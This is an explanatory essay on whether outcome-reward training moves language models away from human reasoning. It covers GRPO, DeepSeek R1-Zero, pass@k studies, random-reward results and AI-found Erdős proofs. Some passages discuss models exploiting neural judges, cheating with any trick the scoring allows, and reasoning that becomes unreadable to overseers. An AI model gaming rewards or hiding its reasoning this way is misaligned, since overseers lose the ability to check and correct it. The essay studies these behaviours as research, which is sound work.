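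Marks and colleagues expect developers to greatly increase post-training, which they say would give models more opportunity to learn goals and abilities that don't come from a persona. This may weaken their argument from elicitation. They are less sure about the argument from simplicity, which might fail if models had to do something very unlike conversation, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but their impression, which they don't support with measurements, was that personas had not become a worse guide to how assistants behave.

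Pre-training data is also changing, as newer models learn from text written by or about earlier chatbots. A model could therefore stay close to that data and still become less like people, because the character it reuses is partly based on those chatbots.

### The pressure of the reward

A rival view is that strong outcome training favours whatever earns reward, whether or not a person would do it. A little training may look like selecting a character, since careful and helpful behaviour often scores well. With more training, the model would increasingly use methods that belong to no character in its training text. Supporters cite models whose written reasoning becomes harder for people to read as training continues.

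Suppose a base model uses a familiar method 999 times in 1,000 and a strange one once. If both methods always work, they earn the same reward, so the formula for training with a KL penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The ratio stays at 999 to 1, however weak the penalty is.

Now suppose the familiar method fails 20% of the time, for reasons the model can't foresee, while the strange one always works. With b = 0.02, training multiplies the odds of the strange method by exp(0.2/0.02), or about 22,000, and the model ends up using it 96% of the time. A human starting point should therefore have the most lasting effect on tasks that human methods already solve reliably. Strange methods should take over mainly where human methods often fail, provided the model tries the strange ones at all.

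Without a KL penalty, the balance between two equally good methods can also shift by chance, as it seems to have done with AlphaZero's replies in the Ruy Lopez.

### The case for leaving human data behind

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want AI systems to move beyond human strategies. Silver led the development of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that new theorems and inventions are by definition not in that data. They conclude that systems will have to learn mostly from *experience*, by acting and observing the results.

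They also object to rewards that depend on human judgement. If an expert scores a plan before anyone has tried it, a system can't learn a better plan that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer rewards based on a plan's results. A system that teaches Spanish could learn from its students' exam results, and one that designs materials could learn from how strong those materials prove in tests. People can still supply the reward if they report consequences, for example by saying how a cake tastes instead of judging its recipe.

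Silver and Sutton expect this to change how systems reason as well as what they do. They consider it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect systems to discover more efficient ones. They say a system trained only on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will need to do the same.

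Silver and Sutton's claim that human-centred training prevents systems from going beyond existing human knowledge is too strong. Zhang and colleagues' chess networks outplayed everyone they had imitated, without any reward for winning. Silver and Sutton also say that AlphaZero discovered fundamentally new strategies for chess and Go. It did find new variations and plans, but self-taught programs also rediscovered a great deal of human theory.

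They don't propose abandoning human data completely. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. They expect data from experience to eventually exceed human data by a similarly wide margin. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues this idea. *Learning from experience* (2026) mentions reports that the company raised around one billion dollars in its first funding round.

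Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret, and that systems acting independently for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They argue that a system learning from experience could notice when its behaviour worries people and change it, and that developers could adjust a bad reward before it does much harm. Both responses depend on people recognising that something is wrong, which would be harder if they could not follow what the system was doing.

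### What each view predicts

The two sides expect different things from a language model after outcome training.

| | If the human starting point dominates | If the reward dominates |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities | The base model could already succeed occasionally | The trained model solves problems that the base model fails in any realistic number of attempts |
| Written reasoning | It remains readable, if the model treats it as the Assistant's thinking | It becomes less readable if that helps to earn reward |
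| Cheating | The model cheats as a lazy or dishonest person might | The model uses any trick the scoring allows, including ones people would not consider |
| Behaviour on other tasks | It changes in line with a character's traits | It changes in line with the habits that earned reward |
| Much more outcome training | The model becomes more skilled but keeps a human-like character | The model becomes less and less human-like |

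Marks and colleagues are unsure what their theory implies about written reasoning. A model might treat that text as the Assistant's thoughts, which should sound like a person's, or as working space, which doesn't have to sound like anyone. Silver and Sutton's predictions belong mostly in the right-hand column, but they would expect systems to depart furthest from human strategy where rewards come from real results, and much less where people judge the answers.

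Studying a single finished model can't show whether starting from human data keeps a system close to human strategy, because its developers will have combined human text, examples and several kinds of reward. Researchers could test this better by giving copies of one base model increasing amounts of outcome training on the same tasks, then measuring whether the copies move further from human methods as their scores rise.

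## Does rewarding correct answers teach a language model reasoning it lacked?

DeepSeek came close to running such an experiment when it trained R1-Zero. Because R1-Zero saw no worked examples before its outcome training, its way of reasoning must have come from its base model, from the rewards or from both.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say they left out human-written examples of reasoning because they suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration" and would keep a model from finding better ways to reason that people don't use. The paper's supplement gives a more modest reason: the solutions people write down often omit the checking and second thoughts behind them. If so, a model that stops copying written solutions might reason more like a person working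 through a problem.

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3 Base, a network with 671 billion weights that uses 37 billion of them for each token. The prompt told it to write its reasoning and then its answer, with markers around each. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, which a program checked, and half was for using the markers. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. It decided against using a neural network as a judge because models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

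The training algorithm was *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of G answers. R1-Zero wrote 16.
2. Each answer i earns a reward rᵢ. Its *advantage* is how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
3. Training adjusts the weights to increase the group's average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL.

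Here ρᵢ is the new model's probability of writing answer i divided by the old model's. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as likely in a single update doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term is a KL penalty of strength β.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

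The KL penalty did little to keep R1-Zero near its human-like starting point. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. So over 10,400 steps, the penalty could slow the model's departure from human text but not put a fixed limit on it.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question several times and was graded on its most common answer. Human competitors average 37.8%.

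DeepSeek also trained a version that first learned from thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning and then received outcome rewards. Comparing it with R1-Zero is a rough test of whether human examples limit a model.

| Test | R1-Zero | Human-like examples first |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 70.7% |
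| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Codeforces (programming, percentile among people) | 80.4 | 90.5 |

R1-Zero did better than the second version at mathematics and science but worse at programming. The comparison is imperfect because training also rewarded the second version for keeping to one language, which R1-Zero often failed to do. These results therefore give DeepSeek's suspicion some support in mathematics but not in general.

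### Where did the self-checking come from?

As training went on, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek highlights one example, which it calls an "aha moment". Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "wait" several times, used the phrase "aha moment" itself, and went back over its steps.

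DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

These counts probably exaggerate the change in how the model reasoned, because they are totals and longer answers contain more of most words. The late rise of "wait" also came at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. Answers became much longer and more accurate at that point, so the higher limit may explain part of what looks like a sudden discovery.

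The base model may also have been able to check its work already. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite three studies that trace self-checking in trained models to their base models. Yue and Chen's team also saw signs of self-checking when they generated 2,048 answers to each of the hardest questions on the 2024 AIME. The correct solutions they picked out from the base model tended to be long and to include reflection.

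DeepSeek says that V3 Base was trained on a great deal of written reasoning. Its training text came from web pages and e-books, with much mathematics and code, and some of the pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. To test whether a model could learn to reason without training on the output of reasoning models, DeepSeek used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. After outcome training, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 one, while the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Because Qwen2-Math-7B predates o1, the gains are unlikely to have come from copying o1. But the model may still have learned to correct itself from human writing, since people write "wait, that's wrong" in online discussions of mathematics.

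The starting model matters. In DeepSeek's early trials, outcome training did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger but specialises in mathematics, so what a model has already learned may matter as much as its size.

R1-Zero's best-known habit is therefore a human one that training made more frequent. It's still unclear whether the rewards also let it solve problems its base model couldn't. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% isn't enough to tell, because it measures success on a single attempt.

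### Pass@k

To separate a new ability from an old one that has become more reliable, researchers let both models try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers have to estimate this from a sample. They generate n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

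where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the sample are all wrong. With four answers, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs and three contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 0.5. Using c/n for p in the first formula would give 0.44. That shortcut gives too low a figure on average, whereas the longer formula is *unbiased*, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

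Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.02 and problem B with probability 0.01. After outcome training, it solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, the results are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The trained model is 30 times as likely as the base model to solve a problem in one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 48 attempts. With 256 attempts, the base model solves problem A 99% of the time and problem B 92% of the time.

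GRPO could produce this result because training on one problem changes the weights the model uses for others. In groups of 16 answers, the base model solves problem A at least once in 28% of groups and problem B in only 15%. If the approach that works for A fails on B, reinforcing it for A can make correct answers to B rarer. Eventually no group contains a correct answer to B, so training has none to reinforce and does not restore the model's ability to solve it.

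### The case that training only sharpens

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and several Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained on outcomes. They also tested programming and questions about images, where the starting models had usually already learned to follow instructions because outcome training is unstable without that step.

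In every area, the trained models did better with few attempts, but the base or starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This usually took tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Two trained models known for strong AIME scores began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind too.

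Yue and colleagues also followed one model during training. Its single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. All six training algorithms they tried left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's single-attempt score and the base model's pass@256. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's helped a little but did not close the gap. Adding a KL penalty left single-attempt scores about the same and made pass@128 much worse. In AlphaStar, by contrast, a KL penalty helped preserve a variety of strategies.

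On the 2024 AIME, the problems that the trained model solved were almost all among those the base model could solve. The researchers also asked how surprising the trained model's answers were to the base model, using a measure called *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token)),

where T is the number of tokens and P(token) is the probability that the base model gives each one after reading those before it. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, similar to the answers the base model was most inclined to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that its reasoning already existed in the base model.

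This last evidence is weak. It comes from two AIME problems, with 16 answers each from the base and trained models, and perplexity is an average that can hide a single unlikely step. Suppose the base model gives one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same odds DeepMind gave for a person playing move 37. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests several explanations by intervening on a base model as it works on hard competition problems, and its subtitle describes the training's contribution as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

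Yue and colleagues got a different result from distillation. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to copy the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 scored well above its base model however many attempts each was given. They infer that copying a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while outcome training can't. DeepSeek also got better results from distillation on smaller models. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of outcome training, and 72.6% when trained to copy R1 instead.

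But R1 itself had extensive outcome training, and it is also far larger and started from a better base model, V3 Base. The distillation result shows that R1 can do things the small base model can't. Testing whether R1 can do things V3 Base can't would require giving V3 Base many attempts at the same problems.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and this is a bigger problem when it gets more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

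In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), uses the same formula as pass@k, but c is the number of these successes. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained on outcomes that Yue and colleagues had also tested. A smaller model judged each chain of thought several times.

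The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after Alibaba had collected the base model's training text. The advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, since the base model could already solve them properly in a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

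Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning. Sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time, so 41% of answers are correct. In a large group of solutions, GRPO then gives sound ones an average advantage of about 1.0 and unsound ones about −0.4. Sound reasoning becomes more common although nobody checks it, just as good moves get more credit than bad ones over many games when only the result is scored.

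The same calculation gives an advantage of 1.2 to any solution that reaches the right answer, even if its reasoning is unsound. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also concludes that rewarding answers isn't enough to make a model's written reasoning checkable or to make its answers depend on that reasoning.

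Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading some solutions themselves. They took the hardest AIME questions each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of six questions, and the trained model to four of six. In similar checks on an easier set of problems, they found valid solutions to 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one.

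These human checks are evidence against lucky guessing as the main explanation, but they cover few problems. Wen and colleagues' automated checks cover far more, but they rely on a judge model with only 8 billion weights, trained on output from DeepSeek's R1. It may give higher marks to solutions written in the style of a reasoning model. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its verdicts by hand and tried several rules for combining repeated verdicts.

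Programming is a better test, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves there. But the later conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* reports that outcome training can extend what models can solve in both mathematics and programming. So the two sides have reached opposite conclusions even where guessing is not much of a problem.

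### New skills from old ones

Existing tests make it hard to say what a model could do before training, because nobody knows exactly what it has read. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing skills for the model to learn. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters, such as by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. They first trained Llama 3.1 on correct solutions for each function separately, with the definitions removed. The model then had to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another, seeing only their names.

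The researchers gave copies of this model different kinds of further training. One copy received outcome rewards for problems with a single function, and another for problems that combined two. A third learned to imitate correct solutions to the two-function problems. In this second stage, the test problems used functions that the models had not practised combining.

| Further training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three |
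|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards, one function | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation, two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Outcome rewards, two functions | 64% | 27% |

Outcome training on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1% to about 15%, though the model had never trained on combinations of more than two. Before this training, more than half of its errors on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination altogether. Afterwards, that error disappeared, and most remaining errors came from carrying out a single function incorrectly.

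The pass@k curves help explain why Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities. On easy problems, the untrained copy caught up as attempts increased. On problems with five functions, a copy trained on a mixture of one- and two-function problems began 4 points ahead, and its lead grew to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies used problems the base models could already solve, so training on them did little to encourage a new skill.

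Even if the trained model's lead grows with more attempts, the original model may eventually catch up. If one model solves a problem 4% of the time and another 0.01% of the time, the gap in their chances of having solved it grows from about 4 percentage points after one attempt to about 97 after 100. After 100,000 attempts, both will almost certainly have solved it. The experiment does show that outcome training enabled the model to find solutions that the original model would rarely have found in a thousand tries.

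The skill also carried over to Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics scored about 17% on problems with three numbers. After practice at combining string functions, it scored 35%, without any outcome training on Countdown. A model that had learned to combine functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

However, Llama had presumably seen many nested functions in ordinary code. Training it on single functions may have taught it to ignore combinations, in which case the rewards would have restored part of an old skill. The transfer to Countdown makes this less of a concern, but the experiment can't rule it out. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that invented tasks may not capture the complexity of real reasoning.

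This skill is familiar to people, even if it was new to the model. Yuan and colleagues chose it because psychologists think people also acquire skills by combining simpler ones.

### Many small improvements

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making old skills more reliable can itself create a new ability. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The model has learned no new kind of step, but a problem that seemed impossible now takes it a few attempts.

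To test this, they trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion weights on four invented systems of algebra, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. The training problems had one operation, while the test problems had two to five. Of the problems that a base model failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

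A model's performance on the separate steps also predicted its performance on whole problems, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. But training made Llama and Gemma worse at some operations they had already mastered, while Qwen lost much less. The drop in pass@k that Yue and colleagues found could have a similar cause, if training made models solve some problems almost every time but stop solving others.

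Whether the 22.6% counts as new ability depends on how many failed attempts we take as showing that the base model lacked it. Failing 128 times in a row is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. A base model with the 0.24% chance in the example would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues, who allowed up to 1,024 attempts, would say it could already solve the problem. Wang and colleagues would count it as incapable and the trained model as capable, even if the two groups agreed on every measurement.

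But greater reliability on individual steps can't explain all of Yuan and colleagues' results. The copy they trained on outcomes using single functions got about 90% of those right. If combining functions took no other skill, it should have solved about 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function problems. It solved less than 25% of the two-function problems and almost none of the three-function ones, so combining functions must have been a separate skill. Wang and colleagues' models may already have had that skill, because working through a row of operations is much like ordinary arithmetic.

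### Longer training and harder problems

Some of the disagreement may come from how long the models were trained and on what. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, while one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested was trained for 832. According to Wen and colleagues, the 2025 project ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning") found new patterns of reasoning after extended training. Its researchers suspected that earlier studies had stayed within one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped training before real exploration could begin. But they also acknowledged some loss of ability as measured by pass@k, so the best-known case for longer training also includes the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe.

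Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 project, which reported statistically significant improvements in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts. The trained model's lead over the base model held up especially well on a recent set of programming problems, and the researchers concluded that the base model had probably been guessing on other tests.

More training won't help with problems that never produce a reward. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 answers will contain a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard training stalls, since the problems that most require new reasoning produce no reward. It proposes a *curriculum*, which generally means arranging practice so that each stage prepares the model for a harder one. Yuan and colleagues'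 results suggest why that could work. After practicing on problems with two functions, their model solved problems with three and four often enough for further training to reinforce the solutions.

A Go program that trains by playing itself gets a curriculum automatically, because its opponent improves at the same rate. Even when the program is weak, one side wins nearly every game. A language model training on a fixed set of hard problems can fail all of them and earn no reward. In a conference talk on their paper, Yue and colleagues said that outcome training in the open-source community may not yet have produced an "AlphaGo moment". They blamed the vast number of possible texts, rewards that come only at the end, and exploration that depends on sampling one token at a time from a pre-trained model.

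### When wrong rewards work

Training can also raise scores without teaching the model anything about which answers are right. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 with rewards for correct answers, rewards for incorrect answers, or random rewards.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct answers rewarded | Random rewards | Incorrect answers rewarded |
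|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Llama, mathematics (MATH500) | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen, logic puzzles (SynLogic) | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama, logic puzzles (SynLogic) | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Qwen's mathematics score rose by about 16 points even when it was rewarded for wrong answers, roughly half the gain from rewarding correct ones. Rewarding only the right format, without checking the answer, raised the score to 55.3%. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from making better use of what Qwen could already do, including putting its answer where the scoring program would find it. R1-Zero also received a format reward, so part of its early improvement may have had the same source.

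One possible explanation is that Qwen had memorised test questions. When Wu and colleagues gave the models the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. But bad rewards also helped both models on puzzles about unfamiliar operations, for which the researchers found no sign of memorisation. They conclude that the rewards a model needs depend on *model–task alignment*, meaning how well the model already does on the task, as measured by pass@k. Almost any training can bring out the ability in a model that already does well, but a model that does badly needs accurate rewards.

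The choice of task helps explain why the studies disagree. Much of the evidence that training only sharpens existing abilities comes from Qwen models doing mathematics, where the base model is already strong. The clearest evidence for new skills comes from invented tasks on which the starting model almost always failed. Yue and colleagues did test other models and subjects, so the choice of task can't explain the whole disagreement. But because the task matters, no single pass@k curve can show whether outcome training in general teaches new reasoning.

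### From small models to frontier ones

There is good evidence that ordinary outcome training on mathematics mainly makes open models with up to about 32 billion weights more reliable at reaching solutions they could already find, often with less variety. The evidence is also good enough to reject the claim that outcome training can never add a usable skill. Researchers still disagree about how often it adds one outside invented tasks, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* described the question as unresolved in October 2026.

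We can conclude much less about the strongest models. In their talk, Yue and colleagues reported a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a Mistral model they considered close to the frontier in mid-2025. Its base model also solved more problems than the trained version when each was given many attempts, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to small models. But leading developers now train models for longer, on more varied tasks, and with tools that let them test their ideas as they work. Yue and colleagues name larger-scale training and interaction with tools as possible ways past the limit they found. Larger base models also solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives training more successes to reinforce.

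Outsiders can't easily check whether training taught the best systems new reasoning, because the leading companies generally don't release the base models behind them. Even with access, pass@k would be hard to use on the most interesting problems. A solution to an hour-long task takes far more computation to generate than an AIME answer, and nobody would generate a million of them to find out whether a base model ever succeeds. Given enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues point out in more general terms. If the test had no limit on attempts, every ability would therefore count as one the base model already had.

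The proofs AI systems found for open problems in 2026 don't settle this question either. They show that a trained system can produce mathematics no person had written, but its base model might have had a tiny chance of writing the same proof. Conversely, outcome training could teach a model an argument familiar to any mathematician that its base model would never produce.

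## Are the proofs that language models find unlike those of mathematicians?

Mathematicians can compare language models' proofs with their own. A proof could be unlike theirs because it rests on an unfamiliar idea, uses a familiar idea where nobody expected it, or is too long for anyone to read. The main results of 2026 include examples of each.

### The models behind the proofs

All the models are language models, so they learned from human mathematics before they proved anything new. Their developers have published little about the later training, including how much of it rewarded outcomes and on which problems. OpenAI's best-known results came from internal models that outsiders could not examine.

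On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used. Those ten also came with a summary of the model's attempts, but not its full reasoning. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI had not shared how it chose the problems or how often the model failed.

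### Erdős problem 1196

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős collected more than 1,000 open problems. Number 1196, which he posed with two colleagues in 1966, concerns *primitive* sets, in which no number divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the whole numbers from 51 to 100. Mathematicians measure such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in it. Erdős and his colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers are large, this total can barely exceed 1. The best bound anyone had proved was about 1.399, according to *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026).

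In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports. Alexeev and colleagues, who include Price, present the idea as a random walk:

1. Start at a number n and choose a prime power q that divides it. If q is a power of the prime p, choose it with probability log p / log n. Then move to n/q.
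2. From 12, for example, the walk can divide by 2, by 4 or by 3, with probabilities of 28%, 28% and 44%. These add up to 100% because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, so log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.
3. Repeat until the walk reaches 1. Every number on the way divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit a primitive set at most once.
4. Start many walks from different numbers, weighted so that each large number a receives visits with a total weight of 1/(a log a). Since no walk visits the set twice, the set's total cannot exceed the total weight of the walks. That weight is 1 plus an error that shrinks as the numbers grow.

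All the ingredients of the proof were already known. The weights come from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes, and mathematicians had long used random chains to limit the size of similar families of sets. But starting with a 1935 paper by Erdős, mathematicians studying primitive sets had in effect always divided by the largest prime, so that 12 led to 4, then 2, then 1. That fixed route alone can't give a bound below about 1.78. Alexeev and colleagues say that researchers seem to have overlooked the random version since 1935.

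*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that earlier attempts began by translating the problem into probability theory. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof, which takes less than a page, works with the problem as Erdős stated it, although Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors, says that it implicitly links numbers and probability. Jared Lichtman, who had proved the 1.399 bound, compared this to finding a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (Physics World, 2026) adds that Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs.

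Tao was more measured about the difficulty, saying in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the problem was "maybe easier than expected" and that people seem to have had "some kind of mental block". But he also thought the link to random processes could matter well beyond this problem. Alexeev and colleagues then used the method to settle another Erdős problem from 1966, to give a shorter proof of a conjecture Lichtman had already proved, and to prove a corrected version of a conjecture seen as unifying the area. People and models shared this later work. GPT-5.4 Pro proved the second 1966 problem alone, while people supplied the chain and two key lemmas for the shorter proof.

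This is the best example from 2026 of an unfamiliar idea that people could read. The idea was unfamiliar to specialists in primitive sets, though each part of it would have been familiar to somebody. AlphaZero's chess plans were new in much the same way.

### The unit distance conjecture

A month later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a better-known conjecture. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number grows hardly faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any positive ε, however small, once n is large enough.

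Erdős's own best arrangement was a square grid. Two grid points are √1105 apart if the squares of their horizontal and vertical separations add up to 1,105. This can happen in four ways, since 1,105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24². Each pair of separations can be swapped and taken in either direction, so each point far from the edge has 32 others at that distance. Shrinking the grid makes the distance 1. Larger grids allow numbers with more such sums, but the number of pairs at distance 1 among n points grows only as n raised to a power that exceeds 1 by roughly a constant divided by log log n, which shrinks towards zero.

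The model's construction keeps the advantage from fading. We can write a grid point as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, so each point takes two whole numbers to specify. Mathematicians have studied many other number systems, called *number fields*, that need more ordinary numbers to specify each element. How many they need is the field's *degree*. The model used fields of degree 2f in which each element corresponds to one point in each of f separate planes. Some elements lie at distance 1 from the centre of every plane, so adding one of them to any other element moves it by one unit in each plane. If there are many such elements, we can keep one of the planes and still have a set of points with many pairs one unit apart.

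Suppose this gives n = 100^f points, each with 2^f others at distance 1. The number of pairs at that distance is then half of 200^f. This is about n^1.15, since log 200 / log 100 ≈ 1.15, and the exponent stays near 1.15 as f grows. The real gain is much smaller. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified proof whose exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Will Sawin, another of the paper's nine authors, then raised the exponent to 1.014, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). Nobody has shown that the exponent must be below 4/3.

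Number theorists already had the difficult tools. They knew how to build suitable fields of ever higher degree and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. A known argument also produced the numbers at distance 1. The new step was to let the degree grow while keeping other quantities fixed.

Sawin explains why this was hard to see. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one field and take more and more points from it. Every choice of field gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but he describes this as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

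All nine mathematicians were impressed, but several thought humans could have found the proof. Arul Shankar called it a "very 'human' proof", though an extremely ingenious one. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group with the authors' expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as long looking for one as the authors spent studying the model's. Nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, because most experts thought the conjecture was true.

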